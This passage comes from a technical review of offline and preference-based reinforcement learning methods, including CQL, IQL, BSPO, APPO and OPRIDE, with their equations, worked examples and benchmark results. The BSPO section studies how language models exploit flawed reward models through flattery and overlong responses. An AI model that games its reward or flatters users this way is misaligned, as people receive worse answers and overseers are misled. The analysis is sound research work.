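$$\mathcal{L}(Q) = \alpha\,\mathbb{E}_{s}\Big[\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi}Q(s,a) - \mathbb{E}_{a\sim\mu}Q(s,a)\Big] + \tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}\big[(Q(s,a)-y)^2\big]$$

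The penalty, with weight α, lowers the values of actions the policy chooses and raises the values of recorded actions. If every state-action pair has its own entry in a table, the minimum is

$$Q(s,a) = y - \alpha\left[\frac{\pi(a\mid s)}{\mu(a\mid s)} - 1\right]$$

An action's value therefore falls if the policy chooses it more often than it appears in the data, and rises if the policy chooses it less often.

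Return to state s1, and suppose the data now include all three actions. Each one ends the episode, so its target is just its reward. With α = 0.1, the values change as follows:

| Action | Share of data | Probability under policy | Target | CQL value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| u | 50% | 30% | 0.50 | 0.54 |
| w | 40% | 10% | 0.10 | 0.175 |
| v | 10% | 60% | 0.90 | 0.40 |

The average value under the policy drops from 0.70 to 0.42, and the average under the data stays at 0.38. Action v now ranks below u, although v's reward of 0.9 was recorded correctly. The penalty depends on the mismatch between the policy and the data, whether or not the value is wrong.

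If the data did not contain the action v, no squared error would counter the penalty, which in a table would lower v's value without limit. Kumar and colleagues exclude this case from their theorems by assuming that every action appears in the data at every recorded state. In a neural network, the effect on a missing action is less predictable because the action's value also depends on what the network learns from other states and actions.

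The penalty also depends on a policy that keeps changing. If the policy in the example switched entirely to u, the next update would lower u to 0.40 and raise v to 1.0, and the policy would switch back. The main version of CQL avoids this by computing the penalty with a softmax over the critic's current values. Under that rule, when α is 0.1, v settles at 0.61 and u at 0.53, so the agent prefers v. Raising α to 0.2 changes these values to 0.41 for v and 0.54 for u, and the agent prefers u instead.

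### The bound on the policy's value

Unlike the theorem about SEER's conservative estimate, CQL's main theorem bounds the value of the policy being evaluated. Let n(s) be the number of recorded visits to s, R_max the largest possible size of a reward, and C a constant that depends on the noise and the required confidence. With high probability, the estimated value of the policy satisfies

$$\hat V^\pi(s) \le V^\pi(s) + \mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\sum_t \gamma^t\left(\frac{C R_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)\sqrt{n(s_t)}} - \alpha D(s_t)\right)\right], \qquad D(s)=\sum_a \frac{(\pi(a\mid s)-\mu(a\mid s))^2}{\mu(a\mid s)}$$

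The first term in the sum allows for bad luck in the recorded transitions, which the theorem about SEER leaves out. The second is the penalty. The estimate is a lower bound if the penalty outweighs the allowance in every recorded state, which requires

$$\alpha > \frac{C R_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)\sqrt{n(s)}\,D(s)}$$

In the example, D is 2.8. If C and R_max are both 1, γ is 0.9 and the data contain 100 visits to s1, α must exceed 0.36. A weight that large would lower v from 0.9 to about −0.9. A weight large enough to guarantee the bound can therefore be far too large for ranking actions. A hundred times as much data would reduce the required weight to a tenth. If the policy matches the data exactly, D is zero and no finite weight satisfies the condition.

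The bound applies to the policy's average value and not to each action, as u and w show: both ended above their true rewards. Leaving out the term that raises recorded actions would give a bound for every action, but at the cost of more pessimism. In the example it would reduce the policy's average to 0.32 instead of 0.42. Kumar and colleagues measured the difference on three offline hopper datasets by subtracting the policy's actual return from the critic's prediction:

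| Dataset | CQL | CQL without the raising term | Minimum of 20 critics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medium-expert | −43 | −151 | +24,050 |
| Mixed | −11 | −23 | +2,470 |
| Medium | −7 | −157 | +885,000 |

Even the minimum of 20 critics overestimated enormously, which is strong evidence that taking a minimum cannot replace data about untried actions.

In the complete algorithm, where the policy learns from the critic, the bound also requires the policy to change slowly, so Kumar and colleagues gave the actor a lower learning rate than the critic. They also prove that the final policy earns at least as much reward as past behaviour, minus a term for sampling error that grows as the policy moves away from the data. They prove their results for tables, linear functions and some neural networks, but leave deep networks to future work.

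In preference-based learning, this bound, like SEER's, holds only for values under the learned reward r̂. Its allowance for noise does not cover cases where r̂ consistently overestimates the reward for an action.

Researchers are still working to reduce CQL's pessimism. In *Peng's Q(λ) for Conservative Value Estimation in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Kim and Oh (2026) replace the one-step target with one that follows the recorded trajectory for several steps. This brings the values closer to those of the recorded behaviour, so the critic relies less on its own estimates. They report consistent gains over one-step methods on D4RL, the standard offline benchmark.

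### Learning only from recorded actions

Implicit Q-learning (IQL) needs no penalty on untried actions because its training never evaluates them. Kostrikov, Nair and Levine (2021), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning with Implicit Q-Learning*, train a second network V(s) alongside the critic, with the asymmetric squared error that EMIT later borrowed:

$$\mathcal{L}_V = \mathbb{E}_{(s,a)}\Big[\,\big|\tau - \mathbf{1}[Q(s,a)<V(s)]\big|\,\big(Q(s,a)-V(s)\big)^2\Big], \qquad \mathcal{L}_Q = \mathbb{E}_{(s,a,s')}\Big[\big(r+\gamma V(s')-Q(s,a)\big)^2\Big]$$

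With τ above 0.5, V is weighted towards the values of the better recorded actions. The critic's loss is symmetric, so it averages over the states that an action can lead to. Kostrikov and colleagues separate the two losses so that one lucky outcome does not make an action look good. As with SEER's counts, this works only if the data contain repeated attempts at the action, or similar ones from which the network can generalise.

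As τ approaches 1, V approaches the value of the best recorded action, even if that action is rare in the data. Realistic values of τ give rare actions much less weight. Suppose that in some state, 1% of the recorded actions are worth 1 and the rest are worth 0. V is then 0.02 at τ = 0.7, 0.08 at τ = 0.9 and 0.50 at τ = 0.99. Kostrikov's group used 0.7 for locomotion and 0.9 for mazes, because a higher τ makes the optimisation harder. *Improving and Benchmarking Offline Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2023) reports that a high τ cut IQL's total return by 16.2%.

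IQL extracts its policy by advantage-weighted regression, as offline SEER and STAR do, so the policy can still find the rare action. With the maze settings, it would choose that action about 70% of the time. But the targets for earlier states use a value of 0.08 for this state, so an agent may never go to a state that it would have handled well.

Kostrikov and colleagues tested IQL on a U-shaped maze, using a dataset of one optimal trajectory and 99 trajectories of random moves. With τ = 0.95, the learned values closely matched the optimal ones, whereas a method that only evaluated past behaviour produced a poor policy. This doesn't show that IQL works when good actions are rare, because random moves often include the right step from a given position, so only the full optimal route was rare in this dataset.

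On six harder mazes for a four-legged robot, IQL's normalised scores totalled 378, against 304 for CQL. On nine locomotion datasets the totals were about equal, at 692 for IQL and 699 for CQL. IQL avoids untried actions altogether, and overall it did no worse than CQL on these benchmarks.

### A support test for language models

CQL and IQL assume that the rewards in the data are right. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (Dai, Chen and colleagues, ICLR 2025) addresses the case where the learned reward may be wrong. It introduces Behavior-Supported Policy Optimization (BSPO), which trains language models on a learned reward. A language model writes its response one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. The state is the prompt plus the tokens so far, the action is the next token, and the reward model scores the finished response. As training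 continues, the language model writes responses unlike any in the comparisons, and r̂ may overrate them.

BSPO uses the reward model r̂ to estimate how likely each token would be in its training data. The reward model starts out as a language model, and normally the part that predicts the next token is replaced by one that outputs a score. Dai and colleagues keep both parts, and train the network to fit the comparisons and to predict the tokens in the compared responses. They use the predicted distribution as μ.

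In the theory, a token has support if μ gives it a probability above zero. But this kind of network gives every token a positive probability, so every token would pass. In practice, the probability must therefore exceed 0.0001. A response has support only if all its tokens do.

To check that this test finds the responses r̂ scores wrongly, Dai and colleagues compared responses written during ordinary training with the initial model's responses to the same prompts. A larger "gold" reward model supplied the correct preferences. In three runs, r̂'s preferences matched the gold model's on 75.9%, 71.6% and 74.8% of pairs with supported responses, but on only 58.1%, 62.3% and 59.0% of pairs with unsupported ones. The test evidently helps identify where r̂ fails, though some of the gap may have other causes. Longer responses are more likely to include an unsupported token, and unsupported responses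 became more common late in training, when the policy had learned to exploit r̂.

### Keeping supported values intact

BSPO changes the Bellman update so that every unsupported action gets the lowest possible value:

$$(\mathcal{T}_\mu Q)(s,a) = \begin{cases} \hat r(s,a) + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{a'\sim\pi}[Q(s',a')] & \text{if } \mu(a\mid s) > 0\\[2pt] Q_{\min} = r_{\min}/(1-\gamma) & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

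Here r_min is the smallest reward. Dai and colleagues prove that repeated updates converge and that, for any policy, the resulting value of a supported action never exceeds its ordinary value. If the policy chooses only supported actions, the two values are equal, because Q_min then has zero weight in every average. CQL, by contrast, can shift the value of every action.

The two-state task shows why the condition on the policy matters. Let v be unsupported, r_min be −1 and γ be 0.9, so that Q_min is −10. Suppose the policy starts by choosing M in s0, then u 80% of the time and v 20% of the time in s1. The updates give M a value of 0.9 × (0.8 × 0.5 − 0.2 × 10) = −1.44, although M is supported. Policy iteration then proceeds as follows:

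1. The policy switches to the highest-valued action in each state. In s1 that is u. In s0 it is L, worth 0.4.
2. The policy now stays within the support, so recomputing its values restores M to 0.45.
3. The policy switches back to M and keeps it.

This illustrates the main results. One exact step of policy iteration puts the policy within the support, because no unsupported action can have a higher value than a supported one. Each later step improves the policy until it is the best policy that uses only supported actions. The first step, however, can lower the return. If r̂ gives v a reward of 0.9, the first step reduces the policy's return under r̂ from 0.52 to 0.40.

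Training a language model approximates this procedure. BSPO uses proximal policy optimisation (PPO), the usual algorithm for this purpose, which changes the policy in small steps and leaves some probability on unsupported tokens. With the minimum set at −15, as in the experiments, and ordinary continuations worth 5, giving unsupported tokens 1% of the probability lowers the average by 0.2, so supported values fall slightly.

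The penalty also reaches the policy in a weakened form. PPO scores each token by an advantage estimate that blends predictions over several later steps, with a parameter λ controlling the blend. The low value after an unsupported token is multiplied by γ(1 − λ) in that token's advantage, because the next step's estimate cancels the rest. With γ near 1 and λ = 0.95, a common setting, lowering the value by 20 lowers the advantage by only about 1. The published table of settings doesn't include λ, so the strength of the penalty's effect on the policy is unclear.

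### What the BSPO experiments found

The main experiments use the gold model in place of people because human evaluation throughout training would be expensive. Dai and colleagues trained the gold model on 57,000 comparisons, starting from a model with 8 billion parameters. They then used it to relabel 30,000 comparisons, on which they trained smaller reward models with 774 million, 1.1 billion and 2.7 billion parameters. The policy was the language model Alpaca-7B.

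The experiments compared BSPO with five alternatives: plain PPO, PPO with a KL penalty for moving away from the initial model, a version that stops r̂ from rising past a chosen level, and two methods that combine four reward models. One of these two takes the lowest score, and the other subtracts a penalty for disagreement. The learned reward rose during training for most methods. The gold model's score then fell for most of the alternatives, but under BSPO it kept rising with all three reward models and reached the highest level. BSPO also kept improving at larger KL distances from the initial model than the KL penalty allowed. This supports the claim that closeness to the initial model is a poor guide to where r̂ is reliable.

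In a further test, GPT-4o compared the responses, standing in for a human judge. Dai and colleagues turned its choices into Elo ratings, on which the initial model scored 1,178:

| Training steps | Plain PPO | Lowest of four reward models | BSPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 79 | 1,182 | 1,202 | 1,225 |
| 158 | 1,164 | 1,195 | 1,254 |

After 158 steps, GPT-4o preferred BSPO's responses to the initial model's 61.5% of the time and to the four-model method's 56.8% of the time. This test did not include PPO with a KL penalty, the comparison practitioners would probably care about most. The published BSPO algorithm also keeps a KL penalty, so the support test may not be the only thing restraining the policy.

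The support test seems to matter, since the number of unsupported tokens per response rose sharply when the other methods began to exploit r̂ but stayed low under BSPO. Test thresholds from 0.000001 to 0.0001 all worked, but learning slowed at 0.001, probably because the test rejected too many tokens, and at 0.0000001, probably because it accepted too many. Changing the minimum value from −10 to −25 made little difference.

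### A rare good response and a common bad one

All these methods rely in some way on how often an action appears in the data. This is reasonable because estimates based on few examples are usually less reliable, but frequency does not measure how good an action is or how accurate r̂ is.

Suppose a prompt contains a false assumption, and a language model can open its response in one of three ways. It can correct the assumption, which people would like best but which almost never happens in the data. It can answer plainly. Or it can flatter the user, which is common in the data and which r̂ overrates. Treat the opening as a single decision that settles the reward, and let each method fit its values exactly:

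| Opening | Share of data | Human reward | r̂ | BSPO value | CQL value (α = 0.1) | IQL value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct the assumption | 0.005% | 3 | 3 | −15 | −3.5 | 3 |
| Answer plainly | 70% | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.1 | 1 |
| Flatter the user | 30% | 0 | 2 | 2 | 1.9 | 2 |

BSPO and CQL both rank flattery first and the best opening last, even though r̂ scores the best opening correctly. IQL values the best opening correctly, but with the locomotion settings its policy would choose it only 0.3% of the time and flatter 89% of the time. Flattery passes every support test because nothing about it is unusual. CQL's penalty would lower its value by only 0.23, even if the policy always flattered.

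The three papers partly address the problem of rare actions. In BSPO's theory, any token with a positive probability has support, so a rare but recorded response is safe, but the threshold used in practice removes this protection from the rarest tokens. For CQL, Kumar and colleagues note that the weight needed for the bound shrinks as data accumulate, and they expect their method to be less conservative than those that guard against the worst case. In this example, though, correcting the assumption overtakes flattery only when α falls to about 0.0001. Under the theorem's square-root rule, reducing the required weight a thousandfold takes a million times as much data. IQL's theorem covers any recorded action as τ approaches 1, but in practice τ is set well below 1.

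Dai and colleagues concede the point about common exploits. They assume a well-trained reward model, and describe a failure to learn people's preferences as a related problem at a different stage of training. When they retrained one set of reward models with 15% noise in the labels, every method scored lower on the gold model, but BSPO still scored highest. If those errors were random, though, they are easier to overcome than a consistent bias such as a shared liking for flattery.

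BSPO's results on length are more encouraging. Language models often raise r̂ by writing more, since human raters tend to prefer detailed responses. Plain PPO's responses came close to the maximum length, while BSPO's stayed moderate without any rule about length. A support test can therefore curb at least some exploits that don't rely on strange words. But BSPO does not correct the 24% to 28% of supported pairs on which r̂ disagreed with the gold model, because it deliberately leaves the values of supported actions unchanged.

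### How the mechanisms compare

The KL pull in the table below includes both the regulariser used in SEER and STAR and the usual KL penalty towards an initial language model. All guarantees are relative to r̂.

| | KL pull | Value penalty | In-sample learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it changes | The policy, directly or through the differences between the critic's values | The critic's values for actions the policy favours more than the data do (CQL), or for actions that fail a support test (BSPO) | The critic's targets, which use only recorded actions |
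| What it bounds | Nothing outright, though a larger weight keeps the policy closer to the reference | The estimated value of the current policy, if α is large enough (CQL), or the value of each supported action (BSPO) | Learned values, which cannot exceed the best return available from recorded actions if averages over next states are exact |
| What it needs to know | A reference policy that ranks actions well | A suitable α (CQL), or the data's action probabilities, a threshold and a minimum value (BSPO) | Recorded transitions and a suitable τ |

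## Allowing for errors in the learned reward

r̂ can overrate a recorded action, and caution about untried actions does not prevent this. To limit such errors, a method can fit r̂ less confidently, plan for several possible rewards at once, or make the policy depend less on r̂.

### A margin on the preference labels

STAR changes the fit. To stop the loss from rewarding ever wider gaps between two segments' summed rewards, Bai and colleagues replace the preferred segment's label of 1 with 1 − ε and the other segment's label of 0 with ε, a technique known as label smoothing. If d is the gap in favour of the preferred segment, the loss becomes

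$$\mathcal{L}(d) = -(1-\varepsilon)\log\mathrm{sigmoid}(d) - \varepsilon\log\mathrm{sigmoid}(-d)$$

Its slope is sigmoid(d) − (1 − ε), which is zero when

$$d = \log\frac{1-\varepsilon}{\varepsilon}$$

STAR uses ε = 0.05, so the target gap is log 19, or about 2.94. This averages about 0.06 per step over a 50-step segment. Widening the gap beyond the target now raises the loss.

STAR's reward range of −1 to 1 already limits the difference in total reward between two 50-step segments to 100, although Bai and colleagues call the ordinary objective unbounded. The margin still has a large effect, because its target is 1/34 of that limit.

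The target holds exactly only when the model can fit each pair separately. Suppose a person prefers A to B, B to C and A to C. The gap between A and C must equal the sum of the other two, so the three gaps cannot all be 2.94. The smoothed loss is lowest when the gaps between A and B and between B and C are both about 2.3, which makes the gap between A and C about 4.6.

Christiano's group assumed a 10% chance that an answer is random, which caps predicted probabilities at 95%, but their loss still falls slightly as the gap in predicted reward between the two segments grows. STAR's loss stops falling beyond some point.

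Shrinking the rewards does not by itself make them more accurate. Halving every reward leaves the best policy unchanged, so the margin improves the ranking of behaviour only if it shrinks mistaken reward differences more than correct ones. The margin also changes the scale of the values. With γ = 0.99, a reward difference of 0.06 per step that lasts forever produces a value difference of about 6, while the largest possible difference, 2 per step, produces one of 200. STAR's reference policy depends on the exponential of the values, so ε also affects the strength of the policy regulariser.

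The margin limits how confident r̂ becomes about labelled pairs, but it doesn't bound value under the human reward r. An unlabelled step can still receive any reward from −1 to 1 under r̂, and the earlier bound still divides the error by 1 − γ, which enlarges it. STAR's algorithm listings refer to the ordinary loss instead of the smoothed one, presumably by mistake, since removing the margin lowered the scores.

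### Planning for every reward that fits

Many rewards fit the comparisons almost as well as the best-fitting one. Suppose people compared two routes to the bell ten times and chose the route from above seven times. The best-fitting gap between the routes' returns is log(7/3), or about 0.85, but any gap from about −0.1 to 1.9 gives a log-likelihood (the logarithm of the probability of the recorded answers) within 1 of the best. If people had chosen the route from above in 70 of 100 comparisons, this range would narrow to about 0.5 to 1.2.

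A confidence set contains every candidate reward whose log-likelihood is within an allowance ζ of the best. Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023) used such sets for linear rewards, which are weighted sums of known features. Their set is an ellipsoid of weights around the best-fitting ones. *In-Dataset Trajectory Return Regularization for Offline Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (Tu, Sun and colleagues, 2024) summarises their finding that a policy trained on the best-fitting reward can fail where a pessimistic policy comes close to the optimum.

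Zhan, Uehara and colleagues (2023), in *Provable Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, extended the idea to general classes of reward function, including neural networks. Their algorithm, FREEHAND, chooses the policy

$$\hat\pi = \arg\max_\pi\,\min_{r'\in\mathcal{R}}\big[J(\pi;r') - J(\mu_{\text{ref}};r')\big]$$

where J is the expected return, 𝓡 is the confidence set and μ_ref is some reference behaviour, usually that of the recorded data.

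The subtraction is necessary because comparisons cannot fix the zero point of the reward. Suppose half the recorded runs approach the bell from above and half approach sideways. A third route, a fast swing, appears in no comparison. Two candidate rewards, r₁ and r₂, fit the answers equally well because both put the route from above 1 ahead of the sideways route:

| Route | Return under r₁ | Return under r₂ | Worst return | Worst return relative to the data |
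|---|---|---|---|---|
| From above | 2 | 12 | 2 | +0.5 |
| Sideways | 1 | 11 | 1 | −0.5 |
| Fast swing | 4 | 10 | 4 | −1.5 |

The data average 1.5 under r₁ and 11.5 under r₂. Without the subtraction, the swing has the highest worst-case return, even though it ranks last under r₂. With the subtraction, the agent chooses the route from above. If r₁ is correct, this caution lowers the agent's return by 2.

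Unlike the conservative estimates in SEER and CQL, this worst case can bound value under r. Write G(π; r′) for the quantity in square brackets, and suppose that the confidence set contains the human reward, as it does with high probability if ζ is large enough. Then, for any target policy π_tar,

$$G(\hat\pi;r)\;\ge\;\min_{r'\in\mathcal{R}}G(\hat\pi;r')\;\ge\;\min_{r'\in\mathcal{R}}G(\pi_{\text{tar}};r')\;\ge\;G(\pi_{\text{tar}};r)-C\,\xi$$

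The first inequality holds because r is one of the rewards in the set, and the second because π̂ has the best worst case over that set. In the third, ξ is the typical error in the difference in return between two recorded trajectories, and C measures how much that error can grow for the target policy. ξ shrinks in proportion to 1/√N, where N is the number of comparisons.

If some policy reproduces the reference behaviour, its G is zero under every reward, so the highest worst-case G among the policies is at least zero. The agent therefore earns at least as much human reward as the reference with high probability, a guarantee that SEER and STAR lack.

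The guarantee applies to the reward behind people's answers. It assumes that the Bradley-Terry model, or another known formula of its kind, describes how people answer, and that the candidate rewards include that reward. If all the labellers consistently overrate flattery, more labels shrink the set around a reward that overrates flattery.

### What the comparisons must cover

Zhan and colleagues define the coefficient C by comparing two errors. With e(τ) for the error of a candidate reward on trajectory τ, it is

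$$C = \max\left\{0,\;\sup_{r'}\frac{\mathbb{E}_{\tau\sim\pi_{\text{tar}},\,\tau'\sim\mu_{\text{ref}}}\big[e(\tau)-e(\tau')\big]}{\sqrt{\mathbb{E}_{\tau,\tau'\sim\text{data}}\big[(e(\tau)-e(\tau'))^2\big]}}\right\},\qquad e(\tau)=r(\tau)-r'(\tau)$$

In the bell example, C is about 0.71 for the route from above. It is infinite for the swing, because a candidate can be wrong about the swing while making no error on the recorded pairs. The guarantee requires a finite C only for the policy the agent is compared against, so the data need not include bad behaviour.

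However, covering every step of a good policy is not enough. In a two-step task, an agent first chooses a or b, then c or d. The data contain the sequences (a, d) and (b, c), which people rate as equal. This tie is consistent with a and c each having a reward of 1, but also with each having a reward of −1, if b and d have a reward of 0 in both cases. The sequence (a, c) is worth 2 in the first case and −2 in the second. If the data listed the reward for each step, the agent would know which was right.

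The simplest measure of trajectory coverage is the largest ratio between a trajectory's probability under the target policy and its probability in the data. This ratio can grow exponentially with the trajectory's length. For example, suppose a robot passes 50 stations and presses one of two buttons at each. The data come from random presses, and the target policy always presses the correct button. The correct button appears in half the records at every station, so the ratio is 2 for a single step and 2⁵⁰, or about 10¹⁵, for the whole run.

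The coefficient C can be much smaller. If the reward is a sum of separate terms for the 50 presses, C is only 5, because an error about any button shows up in the differences between recorded runs. If the reward can depend arbitrarily on the whole sequence, C is about 24 million. The number of labels needed grows with the square of C. Zhan and colleagues prove lower bounds showing that some coverage condition of this kind is unavoidable in general.

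Asking people to compare single actions weakens the coverage requirement. Zhan and colleagues analyse comparisons based on the optimal advantage, where the data must cover pairs of state-action pairs instead of whole trajectories. The number of labels needed then depends on the size of the advantages, which can be much smaller than trajectory returns. But people must be able to judge how good an action is in the long run, and the proof needs an extra assumption about how much better the best actions are than the others.

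### Turning the worst case into a game

FREEHAND's search is impractical, especially when the transition probabilities are unknown, because the algorithm must then add a third level of optimisation to search over a confidence set for them. *Preference Elicitation for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2024) also builds confidence sets for preferences and transitions, and penalises uncertainty by their width, which is equally hard to compute for general function classes.

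Kang and Oh (2025), in *Adversarial Policy Optimization for Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, replace the confidence set with a game. In APPO, an adversary chooses a reward r′ that makes the current policy look as bad as possible compared with the data, but pays for departing from r̂:

$$\min_{r'}\Big[J(\pi;r')-J(\mu;r')+\lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{\tau,\tau'\sim\mu}\big|\{r'(\tau)-r'(\tau')\}-\{\hat r(\tau)-\hat r(\tau')\}\big|\Big]$$

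Here μ is the policy that produced the data. The agent's policy then moves towards actions with high values under the adversary's reward, and the two steps alternate.

Let r̂ equal r₁ in the bell example, and suppose that rewards cannot be negative. If the policy always swings, the adversary can lower the swing's return from 4 to 0 without penalty, because no recorded pair contains the swing. If the policy always takes the route from above, reducing that route's lead over the sideways route by x lowers the policy's relative return by 0.5x but adds 0.5λx to the penalty, so the adversary gains nothing when λ exceeds 1. With λ = 0.5, the adversary gains whenever the policy takes the route from above more than 75% of the time, so the agent has to stay closer to the half-and-half mixture in the data.

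The game would still require new trajectories from each policy if the adversary worked with rewards directly. APPO avoids this by making the adversary choose a critic Q, from which it computes the implied reward as Inverse Preference Learning does. A standard identity then expresses the policy's relative return through recorded states alone:

$$J(\pi;r_Q)-J(\mu;r_Q)=\sum_h \mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim\mu}\big[Q_h(s,\pi)-Q_h(s,a)\big]$$

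where h counts the steps and Q(s, π) is the average value of the policy's actions. The right-hand side has the same form as CQL's penalty. The difference lies in what resists the penalty. CQL ties the critic to a Bellman target at every step, while APPO ties differences between whole trajectories to those under r̂, an idea that Preference-based Value Optimization (PVO) later used without the adversary.

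APPO's theorem bounds the shortfall in return under the human reward. As in PVO's theorem, the candidate functions must include the true ones, here with value functions for every candidate reward. The data must also cover the optimal policy's trajectories with a finite probability ratio C_TR, and λ must exceed C_TR. To come within ε of the best return in episodes of H steps, APPO needs

$$M = O\!\left(\frac{C_{TR}^2\,\kappa^2 H\log(|\mathcal{R}|/\delta)}{\varepsilon^2}\right)$$

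labelled pairs, where |𝓡| now counts all candidate rewards, and κ and δ have the same meaning as in PVO's bound. Because C_TR is the simple probability ratio, the theorem would require an absurd number of labels for the robot with 50 buttons. The main term in the number of unlabelled trajectories grows as R⁴H⁵/ε⁴, where R is the largest possible return. Doubling the length of an episode multiplies it by 32, or by 512 if the largest return doubles as well.

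APPO is also less cautious than FREEHAND about routes that are common in the unlabelled data but missing from the comparisons. Suppose a third of the unlabelled runs use the swing, but no labelled comparison includes it. FREEHAND still considers the rewards under which the swing is worst. APPO's adversary is now penalised for lowering the swing's return, and with a λ large enough for the theorem it leaves r̂'s mistaken 4 in place. The theorem allows for this error by assuming that the labelled pairs come from the same distribution as the rest of the data, so a common route would soon appear among them. When labels are few, APPO protects more against departures from the data than against errors in r̂ on the data.

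Kang and Oh tested a practical version of APPO on eight simulated robot-arm tasks, using labels generated by a program. Like PVO's practical version, it uses recorded next states instead of a transition model, so the theorem does not strictly apply. With 500 labels, APPO's success rate averaged 54% across the tasks, compared with 49% for IQL trained on an ordinary learned reward. With 1,000 labels, the averages were 56% and 51%.

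The averages combine very different results across tasks. With 500 labels, APPO succeeded 64% of the time at pressing a button behind a wall, where IQL almost always failed, but 27% of the time at sweeping, where IQL reached 87%. On the button task, APPO also beat IQL trained on the *true* reward, which reached 56%. Because the true reward contains no errors, some of APPO's advantage on that task must come from other differences between the offline algorithms.

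### Joining pieces of different trajectories

The critics in SEER, STAR, CQL and IQL can all combine the start of one recorded trajectory with the end of another. This ability, called stitching, is one of the main reasons to learn values offline, but Tu and colleagues argue that it becomes dangerous when r̂ is wrong.

Their example has two starting states, s1 and s2, and two intermediate states, s3 and s4. The recorded trajectories from s1 go through s3 to the good end state s5, or through s4 to s6. A trajectory from s2 goes through s4 to s5. The step from s4 to s5 has a true reward of 2, but r̂ is 3 there. Suppose the recorded route from s1 through s3 is worth 4 and the step from s1 to s4 has a reward of 1.5. The route s1–s4–s5, which nobody has recorded or compared as a whole, is truly worth 3.5 but is worth 4.5 under r̂, so the critic ranks it above the better route.

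Restricting the critic to recorded actions would not help, because each step of the stitched route is in the data. A Decision Transformer, a network trained to imitate recorded actions given the return that followed them, avoids the mistake. Given a high target return, it produces the actions that preceded high returns. The best recorded return from s1 came through s3, so it chooses the action that leads to s3.

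Tu and colleagues' method, DTR, combines the two approaches. Its policy is a Decision Transformer, trained to minimise

$$\mathcal{L}_\pi=\mathcal{L}_{DT}-w\,\mathbb{E}\big[Q(s,\hat a)\big]$$

where L_DT is the imitation loss and â the policy's action. The weight w starts at zero and rises steadily, so the policy first learns from complete trajectories and only later follows the critic. To act, DTR asks for five different returns, from half to twice the highest in the data, and takes the resulting action with the highest Q-value. It also trains several reward models and puts each one's rewards on a common scale before averaging them.

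On nine locomotion datasets with 2,000 human comparisons each, DTR's normalised score averaged 82.9, compared with 73.3 for IQL with a learned reward and 67.5 for a Decision Transformer alone. Relying only on recorded returns was therefore worse on average than allowing IQL to stitch. Keeping w constant lowered DTR's score to 79.6, and removing the common scale lowered it to 80.3. The gains support the combination, but we cannot tell from the scores alone whether fewer bad stitches caused them.

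DTR gives no bound on value under r. Tu and colleagues prove one for an algorithm that uses a confidence set of rewards, which they acknowledge DTR does not build. The Decision Transformer's returns also come from r̂. If r̂ overrated the recorded route from s1 to s6 enough, the imitation loss would teach the agent to follow that route.

### Shortening the horizon where values disagree

*OPRIDE* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) shortens the critic's horizon where its models disagree. It trains several reward models, each with its own value function, and uses a smaller discount factor in the critic's target where the variance of the Q-values is among the highest in a batch. Discount factors between 0.7 and 0.8 worked best, which reduces the horizon from about 100 steps at γ = 0.99 to between three and five.

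Lowering γ from 0.99 to 0.75 reduces the target from 10.0 to 7.6 when a reward of 0.1 is followed by a state worth 10. The lower target is cautious only because the future value is positive. If the next state were worth −10, the same change would raise the target from −9.8 to −7.4. Yang and colleagues assume rewards between 0 and 1, so the problem does not arise in their theory. But with rewards between −1 and 1, as in STAR, the rule could make doubtful actions look better.

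The rule also leaves the immediate reward r̂(s, a) unchanged, even if that reward caused the disagreement. If all the models overrate an action equally, their variance does not reflect the error. OPRIDE's theorem covers its choice of comparisons but not the discount rule, so it provides no bound for the rule under r or r̂.

OPRIDE chooses comparisons about which the value functions disagree most. For trajectories τ and τ′ and value functions i and j, it looks for the largest

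$$\big|\,(V_i(\tau)-V_j(\tau))-(V_i(\tau')-V_j(\tau'))\,\big|$$

In the bell example, using returns in place of values, the swing's return is 2 higher than that of the route from above under r₁ and 2 lower under r₂. The disagreement is 4, so OPRIDE would ask a person to compare these two routes. It would not ask about the sideways route and the route from above, because the rewards agree on them. *Preference Elicitation for Offline Reinforcement Learning* also studies comparisons of simulated trajectories, which need not be in the data.

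With only ten comparisons per task, OPRIDE averaged 65.3 on ten robot-arm tasks, against 57.0 for the best alternative. In an ablation on seven tasks, a baseline without the discount rule averaged 46, and adding the rule with randomly chosen comparisons raised the average to 58. Choosing the comparisons by OPRIDE's criterion instead of at random raised it to 83, so the choice of comparisons helped more than discounting for model uncertainty.

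Earlier research had found that offline agents can perform well even with wrong rewards, so Yang and colleagues also trained the same offline algorithm on deliberately wrong ones. On a pushing task, a reward of zero everywhere scored 57.5, compared with 59.1 for OPRIDE. On a soccer task, the negative of the true reward scored 44.0, compared with 45.4. But on a sweeping task, the best wrong reward scored only 29.0, compared with 78.5. A high offline score is therefore weak evidence that r̂ is accurate unless the same algorithm fails with a wrong reward.

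## Experimental results and what they can be credited to

Bai and colleagues tested STAR online on six simulated control tasks. In three, from the DeepMind Control Suite, a cheetah learns to run, and a two-legged and a four-legged robot learn to walk. In the other three, from the Meta-World benchmark, a robot arm presses a button, opens a window or sweeps an object to a target. They allowed 100 comparisons each for Cheetah Run, Button Press and Window Open, 200 for Walker Walk, 1,000 for Quadruped Walk and 4,000 for Sweep Into. They trained each method five times on each task.

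Bai and colleagues used a scripted judge, like the one in the PEBBLE experiments, to compare 50-step segments by their true reward. They trained the agents only on the judge's choices, then scored the policies by true reward or success rate.

STAR's competitors were PEBBLE and two methods that extend it. SURF trains the reward model partly on labels that the model itself has predicted. MRN, which Fengshuo Bai co-wrote in 2022, also adjusts the reward model to improve the critic. The table gives each method's score as a fraction of the score of soft actor-critic (SAC), the algorithm inside PEBBLE, trained on the true reward:

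| Method | DeepMind Control tasks | Meta-World tasks | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| STAR | 0.881 | 1.000 | 0.941 |
| MRN | 0.781 | 0.614 | 0.698 |
| PEBBLE | 0.704 | 0.358 | 0.531 |
| SURF | 0.550 | 0.309 | 0.430 |

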